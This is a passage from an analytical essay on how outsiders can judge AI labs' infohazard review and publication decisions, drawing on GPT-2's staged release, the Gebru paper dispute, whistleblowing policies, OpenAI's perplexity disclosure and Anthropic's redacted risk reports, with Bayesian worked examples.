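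The model fits acceleration risk less well, because nobody could develop a fix for a faster training method as programmers do for a software flaw. Withholding the method only gains time, and the benefit depends on how safety researchers use that time.

### Why a clean record proves little

A reviewer applying this reasoning has to know what is in the research and who might want it. Outsiders usually don't know that what a lab withholds exists at all. Gaps in what a lab does publish aren't a reliable sign of a review either, since a paper released without its code may have had a careful review or none. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that few researchers or labs always publish systems that others can run, and that many release decisions have practical or commercial reasons.

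Outsiders can't count the harms reliably either. Many hazardous publications probably never lead to a visible attack, because nobody with a motive reads them or because the attack fails. Harm may also come years later, after other researchers have improved the method. Shevlane and Dafoe mention research on image generation, which later became useful for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. They also recall the objection that GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because its text was hard to direct. Later models accepted instructions such as an article's title, which began to solve that problem. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want reviewers to assess the whole line of research that a paper belongs to. An outsider looking back would have to do the same, and then decide how much of the harm to attribute to one early paper.

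Attackers also have no reason to disclose which research they used. If a criminal clones a voice, the police may never learn which tool the criminal used, let alone which papers its makers relied on. Even a clear link between a paper and a crime wouldn't prove that the crime depended on publication, because the tool's makers might have found the method without the paper.

Withholding too much produces no incident that anyone could investigate. Withholding also makes a lab's other decisions harder for outsiders to see and judge. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open research gives outsiders some view of the projects under way inside labs, which they need to hold labs to account for safety and ethics.

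An invented example shows how little outsiders learn from the absence of harm. Two labs each produce five hazardous outputs a year. The careful lab publishes one of them by mistake, and the careless lab publishes four. Each publication has an independent 10% chance of causing visible harm. The chance of a year without visible harm is then 90% for the careful lab and about 66% (0.9⁴) for the careless one.

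A year without visible harm therefore favours the careful lab, but only by 90 to 66, or about 1.4 to 1. An outsider who first thought a lab equally likely to be careful or careless should now put the probability that it is careful at about 58%.

A year with visible harm is more informative. It has a 10% chance of happening at the careful lab and a 34% chance at the careless one, so it favours the conclusion that the lab is careless by about 3.4 to 1. The same outsider should still allow a 23% chance that the lab is careful and was unlucky.

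Longer records provide stronger evidence, but it builds slowly. Five years without visible harm favour the careful lab by about 4.9 to 1. An outsider who began 50% sure that the lab was careful would need ten such years to become 95% sure, and by then the lab may have replaced its reviewers and rewritten its policy. The 10% assumption may also be too high. If only 1% of hazardous publications led to visible harm, ten years without visible harm would favour the careful lab by about 1.4 to 1, roughly the same as a single year in the original example.

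Outsiders also don't know how much hazardous research a lab does, or how much harmless research it withholds. Two more invented labs show why this matters:

| Lab | Hazardous outputs a year | Hazardous outputs it publishes | Chance of a year without visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| Careless | 5 | 4 | 66% |
| Careless, with little hazardous research | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Publishes nothing at all | 5 | 0 | 100% |

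The third lab catches nothing, but its record looks the same as the careful lab's because it produces so few hazardous outputs. The fourth has the best record, but it has also withheld everything useful. Ranking labs by visible harm would reward it for withholding too much. An outsider would need to know how many hazardous outputs each lab produced and what else it held back to tell the four apart, and only someone with access to the unpublished work could find that out.

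### A dispute about keeping policies secret

Outsiders who can't judge the results of a lab's infohazard review policy might still hope to read the policy. Whether labs should let them came up in May 2024, after Anthropic published *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*. *Reflections* described the company's experience with a policy that requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) posted the text on LessWrong, where Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI labs' safety commitments, discussed the question with an Anthropic employee in the comments.

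The exchange began with a different kind of policy, one that let Anthropic staff anonymously report failures to follow the company's scaling policy. Stein-Perlman welcomed the announcement but wanted more details. He couldn't imagine how sharing them would do harm, except that people might find them weak and think less of Anthropic. His argument implied that if publishing a good policy does no harm, a company that keeps its policy secret probably has a bad one.

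The employee answered that a formal document matters little compared with whether the company implements the policy and whether staff see it as a real option. The employee said that Anthropic's staff did, and mentioned not having signed a non-disparagement agreement. The employee also said that someone has to spend time reviewing internal documents before they are released, and that readers may misinterpret them and jump to conclusions.

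Stein-Perlman replied that a company could publish as much as Anthropic had and still have a weak or fake system. He thought details mattered less for policies on reporting failures than for some others, such as infohazard review. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it had a formal review, which he expected to be good, though he wasn't confident. He wouldn't necessarily expect other companies' reviews to be good, even if they claimed to have a formal policy. He said seeing the details, "with sensitive bits redacted", would help.

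In the same reply, Stein-Perlman largely withdrew his claim about secrecy. He wrote that companies don't get enough credit for sharing good policies, and that misunderstandings and hostile readings hurt them, so he guessed that it is often right not to share. As an easier alternative to publishing, he suggested that a company show its policy to an external auditor, who would then say publicly whether it was good.

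Another commenter liked the idea of an auditor but doubted that misreading would do much harm. The commenter thought that, at worst, a few people would say mean things about a fairly good reporting policy and use it to argue for government oversight.

For a reporting policy, the commenter seems right. For an infohazard policy, the redactions Stein-Perlman asked for would remove much of the risk that detailed criteria show readers where to look. Reviewing a document before release takes time, but a lab has to do it only once per version. The employee's first answer is stronger, since no document can prove that staff follow it. But a document can reveal a bad design. For example, commenters on Conjecture's policy found likely causes of delay just by reading it.

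### What labs gained and lost by publishing a similar policy

Anthropic later published its policy on reporting failures to follow the scaling policy, so readers can compare the arguments in the exchange with what happened. The comparison applies to infohazard policies only by analogy, because a policy for reporting misconduct contains little that would help an attacker or a competitor.

In late 2025 Anthropic's whistleblowing policy was still private. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invited companies with private policies to explain why they hadn't published them. Anthropic referred to its website and wrote that it expected to share more soon, but gave no reason. It did answer other questions about the policy, which according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) covered whom the policy protects, how it keeps reports confidential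 and what it does to prevent retaliation. A lab could similarly describe its infohazard review by answering a fixed set of questions about who decides and whether authors can appeal. Outsiders could then compare labs without seeing the review criteria, but they would have to take the answers on trust.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, gave its first reactions in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the officer responsible for the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. AIWI couldn't tell from the text exactly which outside partners the policy covers, or how it fits with other policies that Anthropic still keeps private.

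Outsiders also found a possible weakness in OpenAI's reporting arrangements. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article on the news site Transformer, pointed out that reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Anyone who knows where the reports go can see this conflict of interest without seeing how they are handled.

AIWI agreed with the Anthropic employee that a document proves little about practice. It described policies as "statements – not action" and asked companies to track how many reports they receive, how many people choose to stay anonymous and how often retaliation occurs. Anthropic promises monitoring and internal and external reviews in its policy, but AIWI had no details of what these would measure.

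Publishing their policies seems to have done Anthropic and OpenAI little harm, and both got some credit for it. AIWI called Anthropic's decision a meaningful step and praised the company for taking it without pressure from regulators or a scandal. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, after a series of scandals. AIWI and a group of experts evaluated it and sent their findings to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI later expanded the policy, and in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) AIWI described the new version as the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

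This is limited evidence that companies benefit from sharing a policy. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish, so its praise may not reflect what customers, regulators or journalists think. OpenAI might have expanded its policy without the evaluation. Two companies that published may have expected fewer drawbacks from doing so than the four that AIWI listed as still not having published.

### How much outsiders can infer from secrecy

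Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows when Stein-Perlman's original claim would hold. Suppose that an outsider initially gives a lab a 60% chance of having a good infohazard policy, and that labs publish 5% of bad policies, perhaps because some don't realise theirs are bad. What the outsider should infer from a lab's secrecy then depends on how often labs publish good policies.

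Suppose 60 of 100 labs have good policies and 40 have bad ones. If 12 of the good policies and 2 of the bad ones are published, 48 good and 38 bad ones stay secret. Learning that a lab's policy is secret then lowers the chance that it is good only from 60% to about 56% (48 in 86).

If labs publish 90% of the good policies instead, only 6 good ones stay secret, along with the same 38 bad ones. The chance that a secret policy is good falls to 6 in 44, or about 14%. Stein-Perlman drew much the same distinction when he wrote that his claim was roughly true "on my home planet" but not on Earth.

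Publication is good evidence in both cases. When labs publish 20% of good policies, 12 of the 14 published policies are good, so seeing a policy published raises the estimated chance that it is good from 60% to about 86%. If outsiders reasoned like this, a lab with a good policy would gain much more from publishing than it loses from secrecy. Stein-Perlman complained that outsiders don't give that much credit. The inference also depends on labs rarely publishing bad policies. If they published bad policies as often as good ones, neither secrecy nor publication would change the estimate.

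Few labs publish their infohazard policies. Of the seven labs compared earlier, only Conjecture has published a full one, a rate of about 14%. The case in which labs publish 20% of good policies predicts this rate, but so does a case in which they publish 90% of good policies and only about 11% of policies are good. In that second case, a secret policy would have only about a 1% chance of being good. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the low rate whether most labs are hiding good policies or have few good ones to publish, and seven labs would be too few to settle the matter anyway. Outsiders have to base the starting figure of 60% on other evidence.

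Labs still normally keep their infohazard policies secret, so outsiders have little reason to think worse of a particular lab for doing so. They also have little reason to think better of a lab that announces it has a formal review, because a lab with a poor review could truthfully announce the same thing. Secrecy will become stronger evidence of a poor policy if publishing becomes more common. For example, by December 2025, two of the six major AI companies that AIWI follows had published a whistleblowing policy, and AIWI was rating companies on their openness. If such pressure led most companies with good whistleblowing policies to publish them, a company that still kept its policy secret would look much worse than it does now.

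## What publication decisions and staff accounts show

Few labs publish their policies, so most of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from individual decisions and staff accounts. The best documented decision is OpenAI's 2019 release of its language model GPT-2 in stages. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford, traces how OpenAI reached that decision and how other researchers responded. It draws on 42 interviews conducted between 2019 and 2021 with members of the AI research community, including some OpenAI staff.

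### GPT-2's release in stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, compared with 117 million in OpenAI's previous model. Given two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 wrote a news story that included an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, though results that good often took several attempts.

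On 14 February 2019 OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 and a paper about the model. It withheld three larger versions, the training data and the training code. The main reason it gave was that people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale, such as misleading news articles. Another was that AI researchers would eventually need norms for deciding what to publish. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right.

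At first OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it said it would release larger versions one at a time, so people could study each one and its effects before the next came out.

| Date in 2019 | Size of the version OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million parameters |
| May | 345 million |
| August | 774 million (762 million by OpenAI's earlier count) |
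| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Between stages, OpenAI mainly watched for misuse in the real world. It also gave some outside researchers early access to the larger versions, under a licence that barred them from passing the model on or using it outside the agreed project. In August it named four partner groups, which were studying how easily digital disinformation fools people, how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2, what biases its text contains, and how to detect that text. When OpenAI released the last version in November, it reported that the feared wave of machine-written disinformation on public platforms had not yet appeared.

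### What the critics objected to

Many AI researchers disliked the decision. The news site The Verge reported three main objections, with OpenAI's replies.

One objection was that other researchers couldn't reproduce the work. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, said this put academics at a big disadvantage, since few of them could pay for the computing. Others argued that open publication matters even more when research might be harmful, because more people can then look for faults and countermeasures. Miles Brundage, who studied the social effects of AI at OpenAI, replied that the lab was well aware of this trade-off and might invite more people to test the model.

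Critics also thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Delip Rao, an expert on text generation, pointed out that people who produce fake news often copy and paste from existing stories, so the quality of the text rarely holds them back. Spam filters check things like the sender's internet address, which fluent writing doesn't disguise. Rao didn't think OpenAI had spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous. Brundage answered that OpenAI had consulted outside experts and had meant to warn about a class of increasingly capable systems. He conceded that it should have separated that warning more clearly from its claims about GPT-2. He also argued for caution because OpenAI could never undo a full release.

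The remaining complaint was about publicity. Many headlines presented GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, and Rao blamed the story OpenAI had given reporters in advance. Brundage said that OpenAI had told journalists about the model's weaknesses and had let them try it, hoping they would notice where it failed. The journalists noticed this less than OpenAI had expected.

Anandkumar combined the first two objections into a stronger one. She argued that OpenAI was withholding the model from the wrong people, because most academics could not afford to train such a model but a state running a propaganda campaign easily could. Shevlane put the computing cost at roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which supports Anandkumar's point about states. Her argument is weaker for small-time spammers, who would have gained much more from a free download. Whether OpenAI chose well therefore depends partly on whether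 states or spammers posed the greater danger.

A lab that calls its own work dangerous also invites suspicion, because the novelty that makes a result risky earns its authors credit. Shevlane found that many researchers took OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as a boast. AI mostly advances in small steps, so a critic can usually point to an earlier model that was nearly as good. On one standard test, GPT-2 beat the previous record by 0.8 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and a researcher joked on Twitter that this must be what made it dangerous. Small steps also make it hard for a lab's own reviewers to decide whether a paper that moves slightly closer to something harmful is itself dangerous.

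### How long the delay lasted

OpenAI could slow the spread of GPT-2 only until someone else released an equally good model, and several groups were able to build one.

The first was the team behind Grover, the fake-news model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI started the project in April 2019 and published it in late May. Like OpenAI, they held back the largest versions. But they published their training code, and researchers could request the full model by email. The lead author looked up each applicant's name on Google before the team sent it.

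In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project, using about $43,000 worth of computing that Google provided free. He didn't yet know that his model was much weaker than OpenAI's. Three years later he was running Conjecture and deciding what its staff could share.

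OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, spoke to Leahy the next day and described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had given in public. One example was Russia's disinformation campaign on social media during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risks more seriously after the call but still leaned towards publishing. Then he spoke to a researcher at MIRI, the nonprofit that keeps its own results private by default. The researcher thought releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but argued that the field needed to get used to letting a cautious lab take its time before anyone built something far more dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept the model private.

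Leahy's account shows that OpenAI had a fuller case for withholding the model than the one it published, so outsiders who judged the decision from the announcement were missing some of the argument. It also shows that one technically able person heard the fuller case for the risks of GPT-2 itself and still didn't find it convincing.

In August, two graduate students at Brown University became the first to put a model of roughly equal quality online. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, though one of them said most of it was wasted and a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000. In September, Salesforce released a slightly larger model whose text was easier to direct. The Grover team then released its largest version, reasoning that similar models were already public. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that these models contributed to OpenAI's decision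 to release the last version in November.

Google's part in this shows why a company shouldn't be judged only by how it reviews its own papers. According to one of the Brown students, Google's cloud team wanted to show how well its chips trained large models. The team was happy to help but asked the students to release their model quietly, because it didn't want press stories about Google handing out dangerous computing power. A few months later, Google's researchers held back a large chatbot of their own, saying they were still weighing the risks and benefits of releasing it.

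Shevlane estimated that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. He called the staged release a partial success.

### Could anyone tell whether OpenAI was right?

That verdict is about whether OpenAI slowed the model's spread. Shevlane did not try to establish how serious the risks were, so his thesis doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile.

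OpenAI's own staff could not settle the question at the time. A senior member of the lab, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered being alarmed in April 2019 when a colleague on the policy team pointed out that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger versions. An outsider with complete access to OpenAI that month could have checked whether staff were taking the question seriously, but could not have learned the answer, because the staff didn't know it.

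By November OpenAI had almost nine months of experience, and the lack of visible disinformation was reassuring about the versions already released. But that lack could mean that GPT-2 had been harmless from the start, that the delay had given people time to prepare, or that people had misused the model without being noticed. In the first case OpenAI would have withheld the model unnecessarily, while in the second its decision would have been a success.

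In hindsight, limited access for researchers was a weakness in how OpenAI carried out its staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI offered the Grover team only a demonstration of a smaller version, without access to the model itself or any way to change how it selected words. The team concluded that it couldn't do its research under those conditions and built its own model. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but hadn't got access. Shevlane directly linked this limited access to the copies that undermined the staged release. Licensing the large versions to more researchers would have given some of them less reason to make copies, but each additional recipient could also have leaked them.

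This criticism does not require an estimate of how dangerous GPT-2 was. Outsiders could assess it because researchers OpenAI had turned away later explained what they did next. When a lab withholds too much, there are usually no such accounts, but OpenAI had publicly announced what it was withholding.

### What OpenAI's staff said about their reasons

Cameron describes an informal review. During 2018, people across OpenAI tried out the model and compared what it wrote. Some colleagues advised against releasing it before the US elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was in an airport when he generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples for colleagues, taking care not to pick only the best, and they grew more worried. He mentions no scoring system or level of risk at which OpenAI would withhold a model.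 He says staff were confused about how much to worry.

He also gave reasons for withholding GPT-2 other than its danger, saying that the decision was partly "a symbolic thing". The staff expected AI to advance quickly and thought that publishing norms had to start changing while the stakes were still low, even if the attempt looked like a joke. Google researchers had written in January 2019 that a related design might generate realistic long articles. Cameron and his colleagues expected Google to release its work in the usual way, and they wanted to shape the discussion first.

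Hazard was one motive among several. OpenAI had partly disclosed its wish to set an example by mentioning the need for new norms in its announcement, but outsiders learned about its concern over Google from Cameron. That concern was about competing for influence over the debate, which is different from guarding a technical lead. Leahy had at first assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed. Nothing in Cameron's account supports that, though an employee would be unlikely to volunteer such a motive.

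Cameron was explaining a controversial decision a year or more later, so he had time to improve the story. But his admission that the decision was partly symbolic fits the complaint of OpenAI's critics that GPT-2 wasn't dangerous enough to justify it. A lab wanting to look good would have more reason to stress the danger, so his account is more credible on this point than a statement that only flattered the lab.

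### Labs that withheld models quietly

Other companies also kept back language models in 2019 and 2020, mostly with much less publicity. Shevlane gathered what he could about their reasons:

| Company | What it held back | Reason reported | Who gave the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Larger versions of its own GPT-2 | Fairness to OpenAI, whose work it had borrowed | A person at Hugging Face |
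| AI21 | A similar model | Respect for colleagues' caution, though it thought the risk overstated | The company |
| Nvidia | The trained Megatron model | Avoiding bad publicity | Cameron, of OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters | Risks from generated text | Cameron, of OpenAI |
| Google | A chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters | Concerns about safety and bias | The company |
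| Facebook | Pluribus, a poker program | Players could use it to cheat online | A press article |

The companies took similar action for different reasons. AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule while disagreeing with its assessment, and Hugging Face acted largely out of courtesy. An outsider who counted all six decisions as careful judgements about hazards would be wrong about at least those two. Nvidia published its training code, which anyone with enough of its chips could use to train another such model. Because Nvidia sells the chips, it had a commercial reason to publish the code and little to gain from giving away the trained model.

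The evidence about Nvidia and Microsoft is weak because it comes from Cameron, an employee of another company. He was in contact with people doing similar work elsewhere, including at Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, but he wanted to believe that OpenAI's example was spreading. Shevlane couldn't get interviews with the researchers behind the projects at Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

Outsiders can sometimes tell from a release alone that a precaution did little. Microsoft published another chatbot, which its researchers had trained on Reddit conversations, but left out a small piece of code needed to make it produce text. Replacements were easy to find, and one of the researchers linked to some from the project's own page. Microsoft could truthfully say that it had restricted the release, even though the restriction was easy to get around.

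Staff accounts can also show what a review leaves out. In March 2019, OpenAI and Partnership on AI held a dinner where researchers and managers disagreed about whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publication. Someone who worked at Partnership on AI told Shevlane that a guest from a major company had recently designed its process for reviewing papers, and went home keen to find out whether the process should include such a check. The company's review evidently did not routinely check for misuse, and outsiders who knew only that the company reviewed its papers would have missed this. But the story is second-hand, and we don't know which company it was or whether it added the check.

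### Google's dispute over a paper

A company can tell its researchers not to publish something, while a university department has little power to do so. Shevlane thought this helped explain why companies cooperated with the staged release more readily than academics did. A doctoral student he interviewed said that a company paying someone $200,000 a year can expect them to follow its norms. But managers can use this power to suppress criticism as well as to prevent harm.

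In 2020, Google's internal reviewers asked one of its researchers, Timnit Gebru, to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not yet meet its academic standards. Many onlookers suspected the company of trying to suppress discussion of those risks, and Gebru left Google over the dispute.

Google and its critics were not arguing about an information hazard. The paper warned about a technology that Google was developing, so publishing it could have hurt the company's reputation, but it is hard to see how it would have helped someone do deliberate harm or build a stronger model. Competition is also an unlikely motive, because a critique of large models gives rivals no technical advantage. The remaining explanations are the paper's quality, which Google cited, and the company's reputation, which its critics suspected was the reason.

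Gebru and her co-authors published the paper at a conference in 2021, which gave outsiders an unusual chance to examine work that the company's reviewers had wanted to hold back. Its acceptance shows that academic reviewers thought a version of it was good enough to publish. This makes Google's explanation less convincing but doesn't disprove it, because the paper may have been improved in the meantime and Google may have had stricter standards than the conference. Checking whether Google really applied such standards would require comparing its reviewers' comments on Gebru's paper with their comments on equally rough papers that were favorable to the company.

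The dispute showed that Google reviewed papers before publication and that its internal reviewers could ask an author not to publish. It is weaker evidence of how Google handled hazardous research. A process that blocked criticism to protect the company's reputation might still have been good at catching dangerous papers, although staff would have had less reason to trust it.

Reuters reported in 2020 on Google's review of papers on "sensitive topics", the *Financial Times* in 2025 on tighter publication rules at Google DeepMind, and *Wired* in 2025 on a dispute over OpenAI's economic research. None of these is clearly infohazard review. Economic findings can embarrass an AI company without helping anyone do harm, and tighter rules at a company with products to sell may protect its lead, the public or both. Outsiders would need to know why reviewers delayed or rejected a particular paper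 before treating the decision as evidence of how the company handles hazards.

### A decision to publish

Some decisions to publish are also informative, particularly when a lab had a reason to keep the material secret. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. Labs typically guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

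OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Pachocki, reports the measurements and makes perplexity the basis of a proposal for governing AI. A perplexity of two means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. OpenAI gives the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower score means better predictions. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and had reached about 0.76 by the time a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the models gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to about 47%.

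Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that they won't cross until they can monitor and understand their models better. Such limits are hard to negotiate if every company keeps its score secret, so OpenAI had a reason to disclose its own first.

He explains the decision to publish only briefly, writing that it "took some consideration" because the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures mattered more. He doesn't say who considered it, whether they followed a written procedure, or whether anyone argued against publishing. An outsider can tell from this that OpenAI weighed a competitive disadvantage against a safety benefit, but not whether the figures went through an infohazard review.

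Pachocki also doesn't discuss whether the figures carry acceleration risk, though they might carry a little. The essay gives no training methods, but it shows that OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, and a rival that had lost interest in this stage of training might return to it after seeing this. The newsletter writer thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, before they began to improve again. A careful reviewer would have asked what a competitor could learn from that pattern, and OpenAI's reviewers may have asked this and decided that competitors already knew.

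The competitive disadvantage of publishing makes the decision more informative than it would be if every motive had favoured it. But OpenAI may also have published for the sake of its reputation. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggested that the company also wanted to stay in the news and set the standard that its competitors would follow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. Neither shows that the safety reason was insincere, and all three motives could have played a part.

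As of the end of November 2026, no one was known to have said that OpenAI should have kept the figures private. Critics focused on the measure. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy. Most of the reactions thezvi collected welcomed the disclosure, and he called on Anthropic, Google and others to do the same. Microsoft did so, publishing a score of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, which it had tested on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's permission.

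Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quoted, argued that OpenAI's release showed that such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive. That doesn't follow, because OpenAI acknowledged a downside and published anyway. Another lab could also lose more by publishing, for example if its scores were worse than its customers assumed.

Thezvi also suggested a legal reason for Anthropic's silence. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December, during which the law restricts what a company can say. If it published an important figure that was missing from the sale documents, investors might sue over the omission. Thezvi was guessing about Anthropic's reasons, but an outsider comparing the companies that month could easily have mistaken legal caution for secrecy about safety.

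### What researchers thought of review

Public arguments about these decisions overrepresent people with strong opinions. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a broader group. They emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. They responded between 16 September and 13 October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the largest GPT-2.

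Fifty-nine percent of respondents supported "pre-publication review" for "work that has some chance of adverse impact". Most also supported sharing all aspects of research openly, but they differed on what sharing should be compulsory. While 84% thought researchers should have to share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought they should have to share the trained model. OpenAI had published a paper and withheld the largest models, so its decision was closer to the majority view than the angry response suggested.

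Researchers who cared about how society governs AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. Its phrase "some chance of adverse impact" could describe a small fraction of papers or nearly all of them. A researcher can also support review in general but object when it delays their own work. Respondents trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations more than technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, so their support for review may not extend to review by an employer. Opinions may also have changed a good deal since 2019, as AI has become far more capable.

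### Why known cases give no error rate

The share of known decisions that were mistakes is not a reliable measure of how well labs review research, because decisions become public for reasons connected with their quality. Staff are more likely to complain about a decision they think is wrong, and a journalist is more likely to write about a dispute than about a paper that passed without comment. How many complaints become public also depends on how safe staff feel speaking up.

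Suppose two labs each make 200 decisions a year. The first gets 10 wrong and the second 40. At the first lab, staff speak freely, and 20% of the wrong decisions become public. At the second, staff fear for their jobs, so only 5% of the wrong decisions become public. At both labs, 1% of the sound decisions also become public because someone disagreed with them.

| | Lab with open staff | Lab with fearful staff |
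|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions | 10 (5%) | 40 (20%) |
| Wrong decisions that become public | 2 | 2 |
| Sound decisions that become public | About 2 | About 2 |

The public records of the two labs look the same, although the second lab makes four times as many mistakes. An outsider judging by those records alone would also think both labs get about half their decisions wrong.

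The known cases are more useful for identifying the kinds of mistake that occur than for estimating how common they are. A single reliable account can show that a review had no check for misuse, or that a lab turned away researchers who then built the model themselves. An outsider can then ask other labs about the same weakness. Estimating how common it is would require examining every decision a lab made in a given period, or a random sample of them, including those nobody complained about.

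## What redacted documents reveal on their own

No AI lab is known to have published an infohazard policy with marked redactions, which is what Stein-Perlman asked for. Conjecture came closest in 2022, when it published its policy in full except for the details of its information security. The most similar documents are risk reports, in which a lab publicly argues how much risk its models pose, usually with some passages removed. Anthropic has published two under its current safety policy, in February and August 2026.

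These reports are relevant to infohazard policies only by analogy. A risk report describes models and safeguards, while an infohazard policy describes a procedure, most of which is much less sensitive. But when a lab cuts a passage because it could help someone do harm, it makes the same kind of decision as a reviewer who cuts an appendix from a paper. Such redactions are therefore evidence of real decisions about hazardous text, even though Anthropic's rules on redaction don't mention the formal infohazard review that Olah described.

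### Anthropic's rules on redaction

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and aims to keep redactions to a minimum. It may remove text to comply with the law or a contract, protect intellectual property, protect public safety by withholding information that someone could use to cause harm, or protect people's privacy. Anthropic writes that its reasons "include but are not limited to" these four.

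Public safety is the only redaction reason that is explicitly about infohazards, and it fits misuse risk better than acceleration risk. Anthropic's definition of intellectual property includes technical details of its models and training methods, so a passage about a faster way to train models would also count as intellectual property. If it were redacted under that label, readers couldn't tell whether the motive was to avoid speeding up AI development or to protect the company's intellectual property.

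Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version, but it only aims to give a brief reason for each, and it warns that many of the reasons will be very general.

At Anthropic, all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. The company expects these employees to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. They can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

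The protection 200 readers provide depends on how likely each is to notice a misleading redaction and complain. If each independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one complaint would be about 87%. At 0.1%, it would be about 18%. The true chance is probably lower than if readers acted independently, since colleagues hear the same explanations and work for the same company. A complaint might also stay inside Anthropic, so outsiders can't conclude from silence that all 200 were satisfied.

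The same arithmetic explains why a lab might not extend this check to its most hazardous research. If 200 people are each 99% reliable, Conjecture's formula gives only a 13% chance that they all keep a secret. A lab can accept those odds more easily for a risk report than for a list of its most dangerous findings.

Anthropic also has a rule for reports that are "significantly redacted", meaning that the missing information is important enough that someone reading only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the officer responsible for the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, can each decide that a report meets this description. Anthropic must commission an outside review of such a report only if it also covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable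 if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

Anthropic judged in August that its models had not reached that level, so no redaction in the August report could have made an outside review compulsory, however important the missing text was. The Trust can ask for a review of any report, but it had not done so for this one.

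### What a reader can learn from a mark

A redaction mark can show where text is missing, how much is missing and why. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists "7.7 [Appendix redacted]" in its contents. The appendix before it describes levels of protection for models, and the one after it describes how Anthropic protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The redacted appendix may also be about safeguards, but this is a guess from its position, since Anthropic removed the title too.

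The redaction notice doesn't show how much text was removed. It takes up less than a page, since Appendix 7.8 begins on the same page, but it could replace a paragraph or thirty pages. Readers would have learned more if the redaction had kept the original length, but when the missing text is a single name or number, its length could help them guess it.

The same contents list has a second, unmarked gap. Under safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, the numbering goes from 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9. This is most likely an editing slip, such as one left by merging two sections. In July, Anthropic promised to mark every redaction. If it was already doing so in February, the gap can't be a redaction, but readers who have only the public version can't check whether every redaction is marked.

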